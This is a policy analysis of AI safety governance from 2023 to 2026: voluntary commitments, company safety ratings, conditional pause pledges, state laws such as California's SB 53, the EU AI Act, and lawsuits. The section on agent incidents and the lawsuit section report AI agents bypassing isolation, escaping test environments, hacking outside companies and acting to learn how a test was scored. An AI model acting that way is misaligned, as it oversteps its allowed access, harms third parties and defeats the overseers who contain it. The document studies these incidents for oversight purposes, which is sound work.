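Whether such a test is worthwhile depends on how likely the entrant is to be dangerous and how long the test would delay a safe one. Suppose a company wants to drive 100 million miles a year. If it is as safe as Waymo, a three-month delay would mean about 30 more injury crashes, because people would drive those miles instead. If it is twice as dangerous as human drivers, letting it run at full scale for a year would mean about 149 more injury crashes than if people drove those miles. The test would prevent more injury crashes than it caused if the chance that the company was that dangerous was above about one in six. With a two-year delay, the chance would have to be above 60%.

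The case for delaying every entrant would also be much weaker if regulators could identify and stop the dangerous fleet within three months, because that fleet would then cause only about 37 extra injury crashes. But NHTSA does not require companies to report their mileage, and Teoh told Carscoops that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. His team had to reduce 1,692 overlapping records to 977 incidents and read the descriptions by hand, a method they called unsustainable. They want companies to report mileage every month by location, with supervised and driverless miles kept separate.

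Regulators would also need skilled staff to issue separate permits and review them after major software changes. California's permits did not stop Cruise from giving regulators an incomplete account of a crash. The cost of qualifying falls hardest on small entrants, which could help Waymo keep its lead. *Regulating Robotaxis* favors open entry partly because one company might otherwise dominate city transport.

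The SELF DRIVE Act could remove the state permits before anything replaces them. Its federal standards would not be due until September 2027, according to Fox News, and NHTSA could miss that date. Brooks warned that the draft would override state rules even where no federal safety standard existed.

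## Voluntary commitments by AI developers, 2023–2026

Waymo and Cruise needed permits to run driverless taxis in California. In 2023 an American AI developer could release a new model without a permit, so the Biden administration asked the leading developers for voluntary commitments. These are public promises to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set on July 21, 2023. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

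- test their models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- encourage outsiders to find and report faults
- help people recognize AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly what their models can and can't do
- research the risks of AI to society
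- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the companies had promised to test their models without explaining how the results would affect a decision to release one. They also hadn't settled when a company should let the public download a model's weights.

The original wording also left a gap for companies behind the leaders. It covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a developer that stayed slightly behind the best released model could sign and never have to do anything. In September 2023 the White House changed this to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

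### Seoul and the 2026 accord

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Seven of them had not signed the earlier White House commitments, including xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not do this promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies reserved the right to change their approaches, as long as they explained the changes publicly.

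By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ten of the twelve were original Seoul signatories. The deadline had long passed, but the other six signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) were not on the list. Three of the frameworks, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, had no capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Cohere's covered harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

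The third set of commitments came from the Trump administration. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its four points. A developer should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and stop them from launching cyberattacks. It should put a dedicated team in charge of these controls, hire an external auditor to verify that they work, and form an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. The signatories were already doing several of these things.

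Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the one-page text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

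The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

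| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | 16 companies, and four more later | 6 companies |
| Not among the original signatories | xAI, Mistral | Apple, DeepSeek | Microsoft, Amazon |
| Deadline | None | A published framework by the summit in France | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
| Who checks | Nobody | Each company reports on itself | An auditor that the company hires, and its board |
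| Legal penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

The auditors could be an improvement on the earlier promises, but much depends on the standards they check companies against. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor could truthfully report that a careless company had met them. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which might produce a common minimum.

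In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power. In December several large developers accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

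### What the companies disclosed

Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford made the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. They counted only evidence that the 16 companies had themselves published by December 31, 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

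The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for first with 83%, or 25 indicators out of 30, and Google got 80%. Meta and Amazon got 67%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed a year after the first companies and so had less time. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the points, so the small gap between OpenAI and Google means little, but the gap between those two and the companies below 40% is too large for such disagreement to explain.

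The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven got zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the highest score, 67%. Anthropic was the only company to disclose a program for insider threats.

These scores measure disclosure. A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company might have good reason not to describe its defenses to potential thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also did little model development, so they had few weights of their own to guard.

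A high score could mislead as well. Companies got credit for steps in the right direction even when their other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse. Many companies also got all four points for labeling AI-generated audio and images because they made neither. Those four points are worth 13%, as much as Apple scored in total.

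The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 42.5% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. By contrast, chemical companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies that did not. Wang and colleagues studied only companies that had signed, so their results can't show whether signing changed what companies did. They recommended that future commitments define compliance and require companies to report publicly on what they have done, perhaps after six months.

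### The July 2026 ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer comparison that covers safety practice more broadly. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action against the risks of advanced AI. It gathered public documents, test results and survey answers up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

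| Company | Score | Grade | Original Seoul signatory | Signed 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

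A signature is therefore weak evidence of a company's practice. The Seoul signatories include the highest- and lowest-rated companies. xAI fell from a D to an F between the winter and summer ratings, and two months later it signed the same document as Anthropic.

Even the best companies scored badly on what the institute calls existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of very powerful systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

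The grades depend partly on judgment, because the experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), several of the experts share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so openness again raises a company's score. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey and all finished in the bottom five, though some of them may do more than they disclose.

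Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open-weight developers, which let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. This objection is partly valid for indicators about monitoring by the developer. But a company that publishes its weights can still publish a safety framework. Mistral had promised one at Seoul, and in July 2026 the reviewers were still asking it for a full one.

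### If a rival releases without safeguards

A company may also keep a promise only while its competitors are careful. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are better than an unconditional right to follow a rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI's leadership reject its safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the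 framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

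The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July argues more fully that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

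For models that could replace the developer's own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, the commitment to delay now depends on how competitors are doing.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
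| At least one of those competitors can't make a strong safety case | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic does not spell out the last row, but it follows from the other two. One careless competitor with a strong enough model releases Anthropic from its promise to delay, even if four others are careful. The company wrote that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, and had clarified in April that it remained free to do so. But a freedom to pause is much weaker than a duty, because competitors can't rely on it when they plan.

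Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards, although the reviewers' first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

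The Seoul commitments do not exempt a developer because its rivals are careless. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. But signatories may revise their approach if they publicly explain why, so Anthropic arguably stayed within the text by being open about its change.

The Future of Life Institute also lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and notes that some of the four cited what competitors might do.

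The kind of harm determines whether it is reasonable to follow a careless rival. Suppose six companies offer equally capable models and one removes its safeguards against helping people build weapons. Anyone who wants that help will use that company's model, so the other five companies' safeguards prevent little and removing them would add little risk. OpenAI's third condition is therefore easier to meet the more careless a rival has been.

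The argument fails for harm that a developer's own systems cause, because each developer adds to the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each company's AI agents break into two outside systems a year under strong controls and ten under weak ones. With one careless company and five careful ones, there are 20 break-ins a year. If the five relax their controls to match, there are 60, so the careless company's conduct doesn't excuse them for doing so.

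Even for weapons, a careless developer's model would make the leaders' safeguards useless only if it were as capable and as easy to get as the leaders' models. If it is weaker, those safeguards still protect people from the more dangerous models.

### OpenAI and the agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI had one of the strongest claims of any company to be a leader in safety. It tied for first in Wang and colleagues' scoring, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute rated it first for risk assessment, citing its broad testing and work with outside evaluators.

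That same month, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Deutscher reports that OpenAI later disclosed that the model involved had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to a New York Times report that Duball describes, OpenAI had ignored concerns that staff raised months earlier about the security of its models.

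The good ratings had not covered this kind of failure well. None of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators concerned whether a company could contain its own models during a test, and their evidence was more than 18 months old by the time of the break-in. The institute had stopped collecting evidence a few weeks before it. But the institute's reviewers had noticed a related weakness and advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before giving staff broad access. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment, but its grade was only a C+.

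The other leading developers had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

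The four companies with known incidents are thus the four highest-rated ones. This doesn't show that they are more dangerous than xAI or Mistral, because they may run far more agents on security tests, look harder for incidents and report them more readily. No company publishes how many hours its agents work, which would be the equivalent of a robotaxi company's mileage.

The incidents show that the industry's best record did not justify trusting even the company that had earned it. No weaker developer was relying on OpenAI's reputation when OpenAI's own agents got out. If the government had required every developer to match the leaders' published practices in 2025, the break-in could still have happened, much as a regulator looking at BP's good drilling record in the Gulf of Mexico would have had no warning of the Macondo blowout.

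A company's rating may also hide large differences in how well it performs different safety tasks. OpenAI, for example, could be excellent at testing whether a model helps people make weapons and poor at isolating the computers that run those tests. A regulator who wanted to rely on its record would have to check each separately.

### Speed against enforcement

One clear advantage of voluntary commitments over laws is speed. The idea for the 2026 accord came from a conversation at a state dinner the week before the companies signed it. By contrast, Congress had not passed a law on self-driving cars eight years after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that technological progress had already made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

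Promises are also easier to revise and can cover companies in several countries at once. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia accepted the same text in Seoul, which no single legislature could have required of them all. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, so regulators can learn which work before writing rules.

Commitments can also prepare the way for laws. The 2023 signatories intended to keep their promises until regulations covering the same subjects took effect. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and California later required large developers to publish them. Without the earlier frameworks, legislators would have had fewer examples to work from. Zuckerberg described the 2026 accord as a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,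 a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" but lists questions it leaves open.

Critics reply that companies are unlikely to keep expensive promises when they face no penalty for breaking them. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The record partly supports the critics. Several Seoul signatories missed the deadline for a framework, and the four highest-rated companies have all weakened their pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws were part of the reason.

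A second objection is that promises can delay laws. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien asked whether the first commitments would help bring about regulation or block it. They seem to have helped in California. Their effect on federal law is less clear, because Trump still opposed federal legislation when he announced the accord. He had resisted regulation before, so the accord may have given him a justification for his position without changing it.

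Trump also praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. Signing the accord gives a company no license or other legal right. But if officials leave the industry to regulate itself because they trust the companies at the lunch, every American developer benefits, including those that have promised nothing. That would be an informal, partly inherited class permission. The evidence for it is thin, since Trump spoke of developers generally and did not cite any company's safety record.

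An accord also gives a weak developer something to show customers and legislators. Anthropic, which has the highest rating, and xAI, which has a failing one, can both advertise that they have accepted the White House's four points. The auditors' reports might help outsiders tell the two companies apart, but no deadline for publishing them has been announced.

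## Laws that hold AI developers to safety frameworks they write themselves

A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 lets the state fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety framework, whereas nobody can fine a company for breaking the White House accord. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois did so in July 2026. These laws require developers to disclose how they manage the most severe risks, but not to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

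### What the three states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

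The framework has to deal with catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a serious crime with no real human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers must also send that office their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

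New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed a good deal from California's law, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the two laws as having "largely identical scope". New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations. Its law takes effect in January 2027.

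Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to hire independent auditors. No other American jurisdiction does, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). The audits are annual, and the law specifies what auditors can see and what the developer must publish afterward (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped one after fierce opposition. Developers in those two states need only disclose whether they used outside auditors.

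*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine American and international frameworks and found that the strictest state proposals had failed while those resembling existing industry practice had become law. John Bailey defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank. He thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

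The best developers were therefore already doing much of what the laws require. A careless developer with enough revenue to be covered has to change more, since it must at least produce a framework and defend it. But a developer with $400 million in revenue could train an equally dangerous model without California requiring a framework from it. The legislature acknowledged this in the text of the law, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), which finds that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The computing threshold has a similar weakness, because a developer with efficient methods can build a very capable model and stay below it.

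### Why a vague promise is safer to make

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards, Fortune reported. It was the first model whose cybersecurity ability OpenAI had rated "High". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, and the group said these were missing. OpenAI said a model needed them only if it could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It said the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

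Whoever was right, outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had named a level of ability and tied safeguards to it. Cohere's framework also covered malware, but METR's December 2025 survey found no capability thresholds in it, so nobody could have accused Cohere of ignoring one if it had released an equally good hacking model. To enforce OpenAI's framework, an attorney general could try to prove that the model had reached the stated level and that the safeguards were missing. If the framework were like Cohere's, the state could enforce only the tests and procedures described in it.

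A company's lawyers can put a rough price on this. Suppose that a framework contains m promises specific enough for a court to check, that the company breaks each with probability v in a given year, and that the state finds and proves a breach with probability d. If every proven breach brings the maximum fine F, the expected annual penalty is

m × v × d × F

With invented values of 4% for v and $1 million for F, the penalties are as follows.

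| Share of breaches that the state finds and proves | 50 checkable promises | 5 checkable promises |
|---|---|---|
| One in four | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Three in four | $1.5 million | $150,000 |

The second row could represent a state with annual audits. If auditors check only whether a company kept its promises, they make a precise framework more expensive, which increases the advantage of a company that wrote a vague one. To avoid this, auditors would also have to judge whether the promises were adequate.

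The amounts are small, though. In the first row, the precise company expects to pay $450,000 more a year than the vague one, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company with these duties. Lawyers' fees, bad publicity and a state investigation would probably cost far more than the fine, and a company can reduce all of them by promising less. Fines this small also give a company little reason to keep an expensive promise.

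So far, there is little evidence that the laws have made frameworks vaguer. The Future of Life Institute found that several frameworks became more complete as the legal deadlines approached, and none of the companies that weakened their pledges to pause is known to have cited the risk of a fine as a reason.

### What stops a framework from being empty

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, whether it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using models internally. A large developer therefore could not copy a framework that has no thresholds. But it could write that a model crosses the threshold when its safety team judges the risk to be severe, and this would be very hard to enforce. NHTSA's list of topics for self-driving companies' safety reports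 had the same limitation.

The law also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them, and forbids a large developer to make such statements about whether it follows its framework. A company that claims "appropriate safeguards" when it has none may have made a false statement, even though the phrase doesn't commit it to any particular safeguard. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a word as vague as "appropriate" makes that defense easier.

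Publicity also has some effect, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Journalists and rival companies can then see what it removed. This puts pressure on a company that once promised a lot, but not on one whose first framework had few commitments to remove.

A precise framework can also help the company that wrote it. If the company's model contributes to an accident, records showing that the company followed a demanding procedure are better evidence of care than a general statement of principles. Customers assessing a supplier may also want to see those records.

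Regulators can ask for more detail than the laws spell out. New York's act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. In 2026, California legislators passed SB 813, to develop standards for organizations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, to create a register of AI auditors and bar unregistered companies from offering AI audits. Common standards would make it harder for a developer to find a lenient auditor, but they would not by themselves determine what its safety framework contains.

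For now, California has no routine way to check whether a company is following its own safety framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but its description is fair. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but the RAISE Act does not, according to CSIS.

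### The Carnegie report on trust and verification

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others to carrying out laws like SB 53. They warn that if a government acts too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits for good evidence, people may be hurt in the meantime. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and it gives public bodies the means to check what they say.

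This is a sensible answer to the dilemma, especially for a legislature that doesn't know which precautions work. But the leading companies have the most expertise. A developer that hardly tests its models has little knowledge for the state to rely on, yet SB 53 lets it design its own precautions on the same terms as Anthropic or OpenAI. The state's trust in the weaker developer rests partly on the leaders' records, even though that developer most needs checking. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

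They also list early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, including how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. Too much detail can cause problems. A framework that names a particular test may be out of date within months, and one that describes a company's defenses closely could help an attacker. SB 53 addresses the second problem by letting companies redact sensitive passages if they justify the redactions and keep the full text.

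A reasonable minimum is that a promise should be clear enough for two outsiders with the same facts to usually agree on whether the company kept it. Wang and colleagues' scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their yes-or-no scores for the 2023 commitments, and a promise to "monitor agents appropriately" would be even harder to score. A promise that a named team will review every unexplained connection to the internet within a day would be easier to score, and an attacker wouldn't learn much from it.

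One of the report's authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, and another works at Anthropic. A member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They worked on the report before taking these jobs, and few people have this expertise, but the moves mean that the companies and the state draw on the same small group for advice about how to check the companies.

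### Europe's "state of the art"

The European Union's AI Act relies less on a developer's own promises. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It sets no minimum revenue for developers, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

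A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code that summer, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

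Signatories to the code promise a state-of-the-art safety framework. The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond accepted best practice. In principle, this stops a careless developer from setting its own standard. If Anthropic or an academic laboratory finds a much better way to detect a dangerous ability, the Commission can ask why xAI is not using something as good, whatever xAI promised in its framework.

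Such a standard is limited by what the best developers have worked out and disclosed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety in July 2026, so a rule that every company must match the leader would have required only a D+. Companies also disclose little about some precautions, such as how they protect model weights, which makes it hard to require the same of others. And if the leading companies all weaken a practice, a developer can argue that the standard has dropped. The code's definition gives the Commission a partial answer by letting it cite research that no company has adopted.

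Such a standard could therefore bring a weaker developer closer to the leaders in areas where the leaders are good, such as testing whether a model helps people make weapons. It would help much less in areas where the leaders are all weak, as they were at containing their agents during tests.

The code also contains something like a predicate device. A developer can do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full risk assessment. Simple benchmarks must show that the new model is no more capable in the relevant respects. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works, which normally limits it to comparisons with its own models. This limit is a much stronger safeguard than the 510(k) process has, although small increases in risk could still add up over a long series of comparisons.

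The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine that large gives a company good reason to spend money on compliance.

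### Lawsuits and investigations

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists unfair competition and public nuisance as legal grounds on its first page, both much older than SB 53.

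The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure surroundings, which the state says was misleading. The state also says that OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

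A developer's incentive to write a vague framework depends on which law it could be sued under. A public nuisance claim depends on the danger a company creates, so a company can't avoid one by promising less. An unfair competition claim can rest on misleading statements made anywhere, including in a blog post. A developer with a minimal framework could therefore still face both claims. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but the total could be large if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

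The complaint also suggests a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. According to the state, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents that break into another company's computers without hurting anyone may meet neither condition. The European code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them.

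Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI for details, and says the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, California was using an investigation to seek information that a better reporting rule would have required OpenAI to provide without one.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The groups want a court to halt the development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same general statute as the first part of the state's case.

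The nonprofits argue that none of the five companies has a realistic plan for controlling its systems, and they quote warnings from the companies' own leaders about the danger. If they are right that nobody can reliably control these models, it makes sense to treat the companies alike. But their remedy would stop the highest-rated developer along with one that got an F, and neither could avoid it by improving its safeguards. The state's suit concerns only OpenAI's conduct, so a court could order the company to change its testing without restricting other developers.

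Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents, and companies that report such incidents are the easiest to investigate.

The Commission may also lack the power to address the problem. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, Europe's state-of-the-art standard would apply to the models a company sells but not to experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 does better here because it requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using its models internally.

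## Government review before release and the AI licensing bills of 2026

Neither federal law nor the three state laws require a developer to get permission before releasing a new AI model. But in June 2026 the Trump administration began deciding who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By early December, members of Congress had written three bills that would give the government this kind of power by law.

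### How the review began

OpenAI had already publicly supported licensing for powerful AI models in 2023, according to CSIS. A 2025 bill in Congress would have required developers to join a Department of Energy testing program and banned them from deploying a model if they refused. The penalty would have been at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

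The Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and trying to override state safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the administration's change of position to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. In early May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a blog post, *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* (2026).

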